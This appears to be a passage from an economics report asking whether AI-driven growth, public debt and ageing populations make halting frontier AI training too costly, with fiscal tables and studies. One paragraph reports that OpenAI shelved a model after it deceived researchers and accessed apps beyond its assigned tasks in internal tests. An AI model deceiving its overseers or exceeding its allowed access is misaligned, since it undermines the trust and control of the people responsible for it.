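Slow growth elsewhere also affects how much money developers can raise. Japanese savers have earned almost nothing at home for decades, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank became one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. But poor returns elsewhere are not enough to produce an AI boom. *AI has boosted the US economy* (Ji, 2026) reports an estimate by Lu Ting, an economist at the Japanese bank Nomura, that China invests a little over a trillion yuan ($148 billion) a year in AI. As a share of the economy, that is about a third of the American level, even though China's property slump has left investors with fewer good alternatives. Lu points out that American companies can raise money more easily and that other countries refuse to sell China the chips it wants.

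Developers also need customers with money to spend. The six largest cloud companies expect to spend more than $850 billion on AI in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg analysis. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, the 2026 spending has to bring in about $255 billion in its first year, after running costs. Five years of spending at that level would have to bring in about $1.1 trillion a year. In a growing economy, some of this could come from new income. In a flat one, it would have to come from other firms' sales or from wages, so developers would have even more reason to build AI that replaces workers.

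### How much of the American economy depends on AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Business investment rose at a rate of 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%.

Economists disagree about how much of this growth to credit to AI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports Slok's estimate that AI investment has recently added about 1.3 percentage points. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put the share at around one-third. But the United States imports many of the chips and computers that AI investment pays for, and GDP counts only domestic production. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*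 (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as AI-related investment added. By that accounting, a halt to equipment purchases would do more direct harm to Taiwan and South Korea than to the United States.

The boom also supports growth indirectly. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that rising share prices account for much of the growth in consumer spending. But Baker also finds that AI is taking builders and materials from other industries, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. A halt would free some of those builders to work on housing and factories, though not immediately.

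Share prices depend on AI even more than output does. Bianco's *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026) counts 41 AI-related companies that make up 49% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. 凤凰网 reports that ten companies connected with AI account for more than half of the nearly $32 trillion the index has gained since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Pension funds have about 44% of their share investments in technology.

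The fall in US share prices on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, gives a hint of how investors might react to a halt. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, puts the loss at $3 trillion and links it to fears that new Democratic governors would pause data centre construction. Prices fell before any of these governors had taken office, but investors were also worried that AI shares were overpriced, so the election may not have been the only cause.

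A real halt could do much more damage. The 41 companies are worth roughly $30 trillion. If they lost a third of their value, shareholders would be $10 trillion poorer. By a common rule of thumb, households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for every dollar they lose in shares. That would be $300 billion, or about 1% of American GDP, though somewhat less because foreigners own some of the shares. The economy would also lose AI investment.

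A halt in training would not have to stop all this investment, since data centres also serve customers. But companies have borrowed and built on the expectation of better models, and disappointing their investors would cause losses within days. Lee (2026) argues in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* that Americans' retirement savings make it politically difficult to regulate large technology companies in ways that lower their value. If the boom collapsed by itself, restraint would cost much less, because most of the loss would already have happened.

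### What companies have done so far

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives safety as the reason. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

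The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a release while competing with rivals. But OpenAI probably lost little by it. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models a week before, and customers would not have wanted an agent that used their apps without permission. OpenAI also withheld only a finished product. It kept developing new ones and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

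Promises to stop development have become weaker. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections. Both changes make each company's restraint depend more on what its rivals do, although neither has an agreement with its rivals to hold back.

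In Gan's model, rivals keep racing when one laboratory slows down, which supports part of Anthropic's argument. But total risk still falls, so the model doesn't support the stronger view that it is pointless for one laboratory to hold back alone. The result might be different if the laboratory that slowed down had been much more careful than the others.

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, their newest joint promise. They agreed to monitor their models, check their own controls, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In the model, making every laboratory spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, and would lower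 it further if the laboratories did not respond by racing faster.

### Would different owners stop?

Post-growth economists hope that collective or non-profit ownership would end the race between companies. OpenAI's history is the best test so far. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The non-profit also kept control of OpenAI's profit-making arm and capped what investors could earn.

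In November 2023 the non-profit's board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that the board's legal power was weak against employees who could take their skills elsewhere, although the dispute was not openly about slowing down. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. In 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on profits and became a more ordinary company, in which the non-profit holds about a quarter of the shares and appoints the board. It has since filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

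Anthropic has tried to raise money from investors without giving them control. It raised about $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. A trust whose members can't directly own the company's shares elects most of the board, and a single share held by the seven founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore couldn't replace directors who decided to pause development, and the new money would help the company survive a pause.

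Shareholders could still sell their shares. A low share price would make it harder to raise more money and would reduce the pay of employees who receive shares. Customers could also still leave. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk has similar protection, since a foundation controls about three-quarters of its votes, but it still cut about 9,000 jobs in 2025 after losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. Control of this kind lets a company choose to hold back, but it doesn't reduce the financial cost of doing so.

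A government that owned the AI laboratories could afford to stop them, but it would give up their profits by doing so. Norway's government faces a similar tradeoff with oil. It has ambitious climate targets, but it owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, which continues to look for new oil and gas.

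## Would public debt push governments to abandon restraint?

Norway could afford to leave some of its oil in the ground, because its sovereign wealth fund is worth several times the country's yearly output. Most rich countries have large debts instead. Across the OECD, public debt is about 110% of yearly output and will probably rise as populations age, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*. A government with this much debt has a reason to want the growth AI could bring, because debt is easier to service when income rises.

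### How growth shrinks a debt

Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones. They can go on doing so as long as the debt doesn't keep growing faster than the economy. Interest adds to the debt, while growth makes it smaller relative to GDP. The primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest, can move it either way. Over one year,

change in debt ratio = (*r* − *g*)*d* / (1 + *g*) − primary balance

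where *d* is debt as a share of GDP at the start of the year, *r* is the average interest rate the government pays, and *g* is nominal growth, or real growth plus inflation.

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 3.5% and inflation is 2%. If the economy grows by 2% in real terms, nominal growth is about 4%, and the government can run a primary deficit of about 0.5% of GDP without raising the debt ratio. If real growth is zero, nominal growth is 2%, and the government needs a primary surplus of about 1.5% to hold the ratio steady. Losing two points of growth therefore requires higher taxes or lower spending worth about 2% of GDP every year, or about 4% if the debt is twice as large.

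| Nominal growth | Primary balance that holds debt at 100% of GDP | Primary balance that holds debt at 200% of GDP | Debt after 30 years, starting at 100% with a primary balance of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.5% | −1.0% | 87% |
| 3.5% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | +1.5% | +2.9% | 155% |

The US debt ratio would rise at any of these growth rates unless the government improved its primary balance. The CBO puts the primary deficit at 2.6% of GDP in 2026. With 4% growth and the interest rate in the example, the government would have to improve the balance by 2.1% of GDP, or about $670 billion a year, to stop the ratio rising. With 2% growth, it would need an improvement of 4.1%, or $1.3 trillion. A halt to frontier AI would probably reduce growth by much less than two points, at least at first. If it reduced growth by half a point, the government would need another 0.5% of GDP, or roughly $150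 billion a year.

### Why interest rates may rise too

Faster growth usually raises interest rates, because people who expect to be richer save less and firms borrow more to build data centres and power stations. In a standard formula from growth theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus *γ* times the growth of consumption per person, where *γ* is the same curvature as in Jones's model. If *γ* is 1, an extra point of growth raises the interest rate by a full point. The gap between *r* and *g* then stays the same, so the extra growth no longer shrinks the debt relative to GDP once the government has replaced its old bonds with new ones.

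Actual interest rates follow this formula only loosely. But *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that the CBO also expects them to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. Rates could rise less if an AI boom attracted foreign savings, or more if developers kept needing more computers and electricity.

The White House has drawn the opposite conclusion. Its demands for lower interest rates rest largely on hopes that AI will raise productivity, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026), and Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, has made the same case. More efficient firms can hold down prices, which might let the central bank cut short-term rates. Long-term rates depend more on how much people save and firms invest, and could still rise.

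The link between growth and interest also helps a stagnating country. If growth fell from 4% to 2% and the interest rate from 3.5% to 1.5%, the government in the example could still run a primary deficit of 0.5%. Japan has been able to carry a debt of more than twice its GDP partly because it paid almost no interest for decades.

A country that held back alone might not get this cushion of lower interest rates, because its savers could lend to booming economies abroad. Suppose restraint lowers its nominal growth to 3%, while an AI boom elsewhere pushes its interest rate from 3.5% to 4.5%. The primary surplus it needs to stabilise a debt of 100% of GDP then rises from 0.5% to 1.5% of GDP. If its rivals held back too, there would be no boom to push rates up. Unilateral restraint therefore strains public finances more than mutual restraint does, even if the country loses no customers to foreign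 competitors.

### What AI could do for government budgets

The CBO expects American debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 and 175% in 2056. The record is 106%, set in 1946. Interest alone would cost 6.9% of GDP in 2056, according to the Brookings Institution. These projections include very little growth from AI. The CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points to yearly productivity growth over the next decade, which would make output about 1% higher by 2036 (Fortune, 2026).

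Dynan and colleagues ask what would happen to the debt if AI did more than this. They start with the CBO's projections and add faster growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from adding workers or machines. Their scenarios differ in who receives the additional income and how many people lose their jobs.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in workers | Debt in 2056, share of GDP |
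|---|---|---|---|
| None (CBO projection) | | | 175% |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None | 126% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 2% | 126% |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 6% | 126% |
| 1 point | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 6% | 81% |

More inequality means less debt in these figures, because the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. But when all the gains go to capital, growth that is twice as fast does not reduce the debt any further. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of that income. The job losses in the third scenario look harmless partly because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the lost output and leave out the cost of supporting people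 who lose their jobs.

In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower, and 30 of those points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security, the public pension, raises payments to existing retirees in line with prices instead of wages, so retirees fall further behind workers when wages grow faster. Only two points come from revenue rising relative to GDP. The other seven come from the effect of growth on existing debt, after subtracting the effect of higher interest rates. If rates didn't rise at all, debt would be another 12 points lower.

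Congress might not let spending fall relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues note that revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and neither has most spending outside pensions, health care and defence. If Congress continued that pattern, part of the 39-point improvement would not occur.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, look only ten years ahead but include more of AI's side effects. They simulate an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts jobs, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of the three. The ordinary boom is a once-in-a-generation event that cuts the yearly deficit by about 5 points of GDP by 2036, to around 2%. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives the cost of each side effect:

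- Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age, who would draw pensions and use public health care.
- About 6 million fewer people might work, so fewer would pay taxes and more would need support.
- Income would shift from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Interest on the debt could cost about $60 billion more by 2036.
- An AI arms race could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

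According to *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle, 2026), these side effects would cancel between half and two-thirds of the improvement. Not all of them are reasons to avoid AI, since most people would gladly pay more tax for a longer life, but mutual restraint might avoid the cost of the arms race.

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, examined the cost of supporting displaced workers, using a method described in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). It put economists' forecast of 2.5% annual productivity growth for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade, into a small model of the economy. Without this faster growth, debt reaches 118% of GDP in 2035. With it and full employment, debt stays at about 100%. If many displaced workers stop working and the government pays each of them $5,500 a year, about what it now spends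 on an unemployed person, debt reaches 108%. If it pays them about $42,000 each, what it spends on a retiree, debt reaches 112%.

Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, reports the Yale study under a headline that makes success depend on Washington abandoning these workers. But the lost work seems to add more to the debt than the support does. Paying each person about $37,000 more adds four points to the debt. At that rate, the first $5,500 would add less than one of the eight points that separate the mildest job-loss scenario from full employment. The rest comes mainly from the output these people no longer produce and the taxes they no longer pay. Payments to everybody would be far more expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence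 and interest.

A second Yale analysis estimated that revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030 if AI raised growth to 3.3% a year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). That is about a tenth of the deficit the CBO expects that year.

The OECD told Reuters that, by its early estimate, an AI boom that also raised employment would lower its member countries' expected debt in 2036 from roughly 150% of GDP to about 140%. That would still be about 30 points higher than now. OECD research also suggests that AI would raise productivity in Italy and Japan by only half as much as in the United States, because their firms adopt it more slowly and fewer of their industries can benefit. These two countries have the heaviest debts of the large rich economies and would be among those that gain least from AI.

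Kevin Khang, an economist at the investment company Vanguard, expects more from AI. Khang told Reuters that it will most likely lift American growth to an average of 3% through 2040, which would hold debt to about 120% of GDP in the late 2030s. If AI disappoints, Khang expects debt of 180% of GDP, because growth would slow and nervous investors would demand more interest. If these forecasts are right, a halt could be very expensive. But even 120% is more than today's debt, and the 60-point gap between the forecasts reflects lost investor confidence as well as slower growth.

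Of these estimates, only the most favourable variant in the table leaves the United States with clearly less debt than it has now. The fiscal case for abandoning restraint is weaker still because none of the studies compares an AI boom with a halt in training. Some of the growth they attribute to AI would come from wider use of existing models, which would continue during a halt.

### Governments that are counting on growth

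Governments may abandon restraint anyway, because growth is far more popular than higher taxes or lower spending. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that "with 3% growth, we grow our way out of this". Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?*, find that 3% growth would roughly stabilise the debt ratio, which is less than Bessent promised. They add that America has reached 3% in only five calendar years since 2000. Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, observes that even optimists forecast less growth than the federal government needs.

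Some influential people hope that AI will solve the US government's debt problem. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reports that the White House economic team believes deregulation and an AI "productivity miracle" will reduce the debt. Pringle quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI and robotics are almost the only things that can solve the debt crisis. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, calls this Silicon Valley's new pitch to Washington. The pitch benefits AI companies, since a government that expects AI to pay its debts is unlikely to slow them down.

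A gamble can also appeal to a finance minister even if it will probably fail. The budget studies leave out explosive growth. Suppose AI raised nominal growth to 12% a year while the government still paid 3.5% on its old bonds. With a primary balance of zero, a debt of 100% of GDP would fall to 62% in six years. A minister who saw a one-in-ten chance of that, and had no parliamentary majority for a tax rise, might want to preserve that chance. The minister would also get most of the credit for success but bear only a small share of the danger from the technology.

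Promising growth makes it harder for a government to change course later. Kent Smetters, who runs a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, warns in *Trump now plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt* (Pringle, 2026) that a government loses credibility if it tells lenders to expect growth and cannot show any a year later. Britain faced a similar problem in September 2022, when Liz Truss's government announced £45 billion of tax cuts and said faster growth would help pay for them. Investors did not believe it, and interest rates on long-term government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. Truss announced her resignation within four weeks. A government that had promised to repay its debts out of AI growth and then halted frontier AI would have to present another plan at the same time or risk a similar reaction.

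A halt could also cut tax receipts quickly. When share prices rise, governments collect more from capital gains, bonuses and company profits. The internet boom of the 1990s raised American federal revenue by about 2.2% of GDP, according to Bove, with taxes on capital gains contributing most. That extra revenue disappeared within a decade. If a halt cost half as much revenue as that boom brought in, the primary deficit would rise from 2.6% to 3.7% of GDP, and after five years the debt ratio would be more than five percentage points higher. A crash could cut revenue just as much without a halt, but voters would blame a government that had caused the loss on purpose.

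### Paying the bills without AI growth

Politicians in a stagnating country have usually budgeted for growth. A post-growth government could set its taxes to cover its spending at a constant level of output, but it would inherit debts from when the economy was growing. It might also want to spend more. In the French degrowth simulation, for instance, the deficit climbs steeply after 2040.

The most direct remedy is to raise taxes. If a halt reduced growth by half a percentage point, the United States could keep its debt on the same path by raising federal revenue by about 3%. Capital is an obvious target. The top federal rate is 37% on wages but 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, and heirs pay no tax on gains that built up before they inherited. Dynan and colleagues describe proposals to raise these rates, end the exemption for heirs, or tax wealth itself. They object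 that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and that owners can move their money abroad unless countries act together. Courts might also strike down a federal wealth tax.

A tax on consumption, with an allowance for moderate spending, is harder to escape. It would tax fortunes when their owners spend them, even if they made the money years earlier. But rich people can postpone spending for decades, and a government with bills to pay this year needs the revenue sooner.

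A tax on compute could raise money and slow frontier AI, but these aims conflict. The tax would bring in little if it stopped the growth of data centres, and if it brought in a lot, the treasury would come to depend on the industry it was meant to restrain, as many governments depend on tobacco duties. Developers could also train their models in another country. A compute tax therefore works best as a temporary supplement, with the money going to one-off costs such as retraining workers.

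The state could also buy shares and use the dividends to pay for services. Companies that try to avoid taxes don't have the same reason to avoid paying their owners, so public ownership might bring in more than a tax of the same nominal size. But if the government borrows to buy the shares, it risks public money. A fund that held the whole American market would also be heavily invested in AI companies, so every citizen would lose something from a halt. To keep restraint affordable, a government could exclude AI developers from the fund, but it would then miss their profits if the halt ended.

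Spending cuts still work without growth, but they hurt more. When wages rise faster than prices, a government can save money by raising pensions only in line with prices, so retirees fall behind workers but don't become poorer. If wages only keep pace with prices, this saves nothing, and the government has to reduce what people actually receive. Cuts to education or infrastructure are easier to pass but may lower growth further. Sudden large cuts could also cause a recession, shrinking the GDP against which the debt is measured.

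Inflation reduces the real value of old debt. If prices rise 10% more than lenders expected, a debt of 100% of GDP falls to about 91%. Inflation, strong growth and rules that kept interest rates low helped bring American debt down from 106% of GDP in 1946 to less than 25% in the mid-1970s. Inflation takes money from savers and bondholders, and it reduces debt mainly when lenders don't expect it. Once lenders expect 4% inflation instead of 2%, they ask for about two percentage points more interest, and the government loses the advantage as new bonds replace old ones. Governments could force banks and pension funds to lend at low rates, but savers would try to move their money abroad.

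Finally, the central bank could create money to pay for public spending or to buy the government's bonds. Supporters of modern monetary theory, which is popular with some post-growth economists, argue that a government can't run out of a currency it issues, and that inflation is the real limit on its spending. Slow growth tightens that limit. Suppose people want to hold cash worth 10% of GDP. If nominal GDP grows 4% a year, the central bank can issue new cash worth 0.4% of GDP each year without people holding more than they want, but only 0.2% if it grows 2%.

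Creating more money than this is possible when many workers and factories are idle, as in a deep recession. At other times, the central bank has to pay interest on the new money to stop banks from lending it out too freely, so the government has swapped one kind of debt for another. This can be expensive. The Bank of England bought bonds with new money while interest rates were near zero, and after rates rose, the British Treasury had to cover tens of billions of pounds of losses.

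### Borrowing in someone else's money

A government that borrows in a foreign currency can't create the money it owes. Suppose a country's debt is 100% of GDP, half of it in dollars, and its own currency loses 20% of its value. Each dollar now costs 25% more, so the debt rises to 112.5% of GDP. If a country held back on frontier AI while other economies boomed, its exports might become less competitive and its currency might fall, which would raise its debt just as its income weakened. Most rich countries avoid this risk by borrowing in their own currencies, but poorer countries that joined a halt might not be able to.

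Members of the euro area borrow in a currency that none of them controls alone. Italy can't create euros or let its currency fall to help its exporters. If investors fear that it will default, they demand more interest, which makes default more likely. In November 2011 the rate on Italy's ten-year bonds rose above 7%. At that rate, a country with debt of 140% of GDP and nominal growth of 2% would eventually need a primary surplus of 6.9% of GDP to hold its debt steady, compared with 2.1% at an interest rate of 3.5%. The panic eased only after the European Central Bank promised in 2012 to do whatever it took to save the euro, and its help came with conditions. Italy has no frontier developer to restrain, but the same pressure could make it welcome data centres on almost any terms or oppose a European decision to restrain frontier AI.

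The United States and China both borrow mainly in their own currencies. Foreigners also want dollars as a reserve, and China limits how much money its savers can move abroad. Lenders would therefore struggle to force either national government to resume frontier development quickly, although markets could still make a halt painful.

Regional governments in the US and China have less freedom than their national governments. California is home to most of America's leading AI companies and relies heavily on income tax from high earners whose incomes rise with share prices. It can't create dollars, and state budget rules generally require it to keep everyday spending close to revenue, so a halt could force it to cut services once its reserves ran out. Many Chinese cities are deep in debt and have lost much of the income they got from selling land to property developers. They compete to attract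 AI companies partly to replace that income, so they would have a strong reason to lobby Beijing against a halt.

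## Would ageing populations make restraint too costly?

Governments can borrow to pay pensions, but most of the food, heating and nursing that retired people use each year has to come from people working that year. As populations age, there are fewer workers for each retired person. If only stronger AI could make up for the missing workers, restraint would leave ageing countries badly short of these goods and services.

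### From three workers to two

Suppose a country has three workers for every retired person. Each worker produces €100,000 worth of goods and services a year, and taxes and pensions give everyone the same income. Three workers' output then supports four people at €75,000 each. If the ratio falls to two workers per retired person, €200,000 has to support three people, and incomes fall by 11% to about €67,000. To keep incomes at €75,000, each worker must produce €112,500, a rise of 12.5%, or 0.39% a year over 30 years. If retired people get 60% of a worker's income, a rise of 8.3%, or 0.27% a year, is enough.

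Productivity normally grows faster than this. Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025), in a chapter of the OECD's annual employment report, find that GDP per person in member countries grew by 1.0% a year between 2006 and 2019, with rising employment contributing 0.3 percentage points. Output per worker therefore grew by about 0.7% a year, which compounds to 23% over 30 years. Ageing would use up a little over half of that gain, and everyone could still be nearly 10% better off.

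In the example, total output doesn't have to grow if the population stays the same size, because average income is €75,000 both before and after. Output per worker has to grow, and workers have to accept that none of the increase goes to them. The share of their output that supports retired people rises from a quarter to a third. The OECD calculates that by 2060 each working-age person in an average member country would have to support herself and provide half of an older person's income.

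Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's director for employment, is more pessimistic about low growth. In The Irish Times' *Older workers will have to delay retirement as fertility ‘plummets’, warns OECD* (2025), he accepts that it may help the climate but calls it "not compatible with the rising needs of an ageing population". His concern about needs is reasonable, since very old people often require daily care as well as an ordinary income. But a country with flat output and rising productivity could meet many of those needs if its workers agreed to pay for them.

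### Japan, South Korea, Italy and China

The table shows the same calculation for four countries, counting everyone aged 20 to 64 as a potential worker. The present ratios and the figure for China are approximate and based on United Nations estimates.

| | People aged 20–64 per person aged 65 or over, now | Projection for 2060 | Growth in output per working-age person that keeps incomes level |
|---|---|---|---|
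| Japan | 1.8 | 1.3 or less | At least 0.3% a year |
| Italy | 2.4 | 1.3 or less | At least 0.6% a year |
| South Korea | 3.4 | 1.3 or less | At least 0.8% a year |
| China | 4.2 | Less than 2 by 2050 | At least 0.7% a year |

Japan has already gone through much of its ageing, and its economy stayed stable. Most of South Korea's ageing is still to come, and its working-age population will shrink by 46% by 2060. China is ageing almost as fast, but its productivity is growing several times faster than the required rate in the table. Italy is in the weakest position because its output per worker fell between 2006 and 2019. Bassanini and colleagues project that if this continues, Italian GDP per person will shrink by more than 0.5% a year.

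Growth in GDP per person across the OECD as a whole is expected to slow from 1.0% to 0.6% a year. Most of the slowdown comes from losing the boost that rising employment used to give. The share of the population in work is expected to fall only from 48.1% to 46.2%, partly because younger generations are more likely to have jobs than their parents were.

Countries can offset much of this without any new technology:

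- **Later retirement** could add 0.4 points or more to Italy's yearly growth, enough to cancel the whole slowdown from ageing. But employment among Italians aged 60 to 64 would have to rise by at least 20 percentage points. In Japan and South Korea, where more than a fifth of people over 65 already work, the gain would be less than 0.05 points.
- **Closing the employment gap between women and men** could add 0.2 points across the OECD and at least 0.3 in Italy.
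- **High immigration** could add up to 0.25 points in Italy, compared with none at all.
- **More births** would not help before the 2050s, since children take at least 20 years to become workers.

If countries achieved two-thirds of what is possible from the first three, growth would recover to 0.9%. South Korea is the only OECD member where even achieving the full potential would not stop the share of people in work from falling. China is not in these simulations, but it has plenty of room to raise retirement ages. It began doing so in 2025, and the age for men will rise from 60 to 63 over 15 years.

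All of these measures are politically difficult. Britain is short of care workers, but its government decided to stop giving visas to care workers from abroad, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. AI might look easier. The OECD estimates that wider use of AI would bring a gain of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year, which is about the size of the slowdown from ageing. The gain would probably be smaller in Italy and Japan, and much of it would remain if AI training halted.

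### Do ageing countries automate more?

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2021) gives the best-known evidence that ageing leads firms to replace workers with machines. It compares 60 countries by their growth in industrial robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014, and by the expected rise between 1990 and 2025 in their ratio of people over 55 to those aged 21 to 55. It leaves out Japan because the way Japan counted robots had changed.

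Ageing alone explains about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. A 10-percentage-point rise in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers goes with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about three over the period. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large. Automation could also affect a country's age structure by changing migration, but Acemoglu and Restrepo get similar results when they predict ageing from past birth rates.

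They also find that ageing countries patent and export more automation technology, so ageing affects what firms invent as well as what they buy. But they find no such effect for computers. They argue that middle-aged and younger people do most of the manual work in factories, and that robots replace these workers when they become scarce. Today's AI is strongest at writing, programming and analysis, which people can often keep doing into their sixties. The evidence on robots therefore doesn't show that ageing countries will want more of this kind of AI.

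More recently, Nguyen (2026), in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, used an AI model to read descriptions of recent innovations by 89,380 firms in 144 countries. About 1.9% of the firms had adopted AI, automation or robotics in their work. The adoption rate is about 0.6 percentage points higher, or roughly 30%, when there are 10 more people over 65 for every 100 of working age. But only 221 firms explicitly mentioned AI, and the link between ageing and adopting AI specifically is only marginally significant. Among advanced economies, even the broader measure has no significant link with ageing, perhaps because their populations are all fairly old.

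Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), however, find in *Artificial Intelligence* that firms in 15 EU countries adopted less AI between 2021 and 2025 in industries where workers over 50 predominated, and also where workers under 25 did. This and the earlier result can both be true, because a shortage of workers gives a firm a reason to automate, while an older workforce may make it harder to change how people work. Older people also use AI less in general. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, cites OECD figures showing that 14% of people aged 55 to 75 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 37% of all individuals.

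There is less evidence on how Japan and South Korea use AI to cope with labour shortages, and much of it concerns individual projects. CareCall, a service from the South Korean company Naver, telephones older people who live alone and asks about their meals, sleep and health. In 2023 the Japanese town of Eiheiji introduced small driverless carts on a fixed two-kilometre route. Cette and colleagues also cite a study which found that Japanese chief executives under 50 were more likely to adopt AI, so older executives may be slowing adoption in the country that most needs workers.

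### Does a labour shortage require stronger models?

A country short of workers needs technology that can do the jobs it can't fill, and that technology often isn't frontier AI. A driverless bus, for example, needs reliable sensors and software trained on millions of kilometres of driving, but it doesn't need the ability to prove theorems. Governments could let developers keep improving such specialised systems while limiting the training of the most capable general models.

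Existing models can draft letters, summarise files and answer routine questions in offices. If this led to a surplus of office workers, it would not automatically end a shortage of nurses. Some accountants might retrain, but many would be reluctant to take harder physical work at lower pay.

Care is the hardest case because so much of it is lifting, washing and keeping people company. *Tackling Growth Dependency* (2021), a briefing for the APPG on Limits to Growth, a group of British MPs and peers, warns that there is limited scope to save labour in care through technology without making the care worse. Technology may be able to save more labour in paperwork. The briefing cites a finding that social workers spend 80% of their time on administration and 20% with the people they serve. If existing AI halved the administration, they could spend three times as long with people.

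The best argument for stronger models is that useful care robots may depend on them. A robot in a private home has to recognise unfamiliar objects, understand vague requests and notice when someone is in pain. For this reason, developers increasingly base robots on general models. Google DeepMind, for example, built its Gemini Robotics models on Gemini 2.0. AIRec, a prototype at Waseda University in Tokyo, can roll a person onto their side, but in 2025 its developers did not expect it to be ready for care work before about 2030.

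Even so, it is unclear how much a halt would delay these robots. They also need gentler hands, better batteries, data on physical movement and proof that they won't injure anyone, and engineers could work on all of these using existing models. South Korea would lose most if the limits of general models turned out to be the main obstacle, because it can gain little more from later retirement. Even then, it could buy robots from abroad, so it would need someone to develop stronger models but would not have to do so itself.

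### Why British care homes need growth

The cost of care depends on who owns the providers as well as on how many people need care. *Growth dependency in the welfare state* (Corlet Walker, Druckman and Jackson, 2024) examines adult social care in Britain, which includes care homes and help at home for disabled and older people. It attributes the sector's dependence on growth to rising needs, rising productivity in the rest of the economy, and owners' attempts to take more money than their contribution justifies.

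The 2021 briefing, by two of the same researchers, gives figures for each. The number of older people with complex needs will almost double between 2015 and 2035, and output per hour in care has fallen by more than 10% since 1997. Care homes have to raise wages roughly in line with warehouses and supermarkets, or their staff will leave. If warehouses become more productive, they can pay more without raising prices, but a care home has to charge higher fees. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

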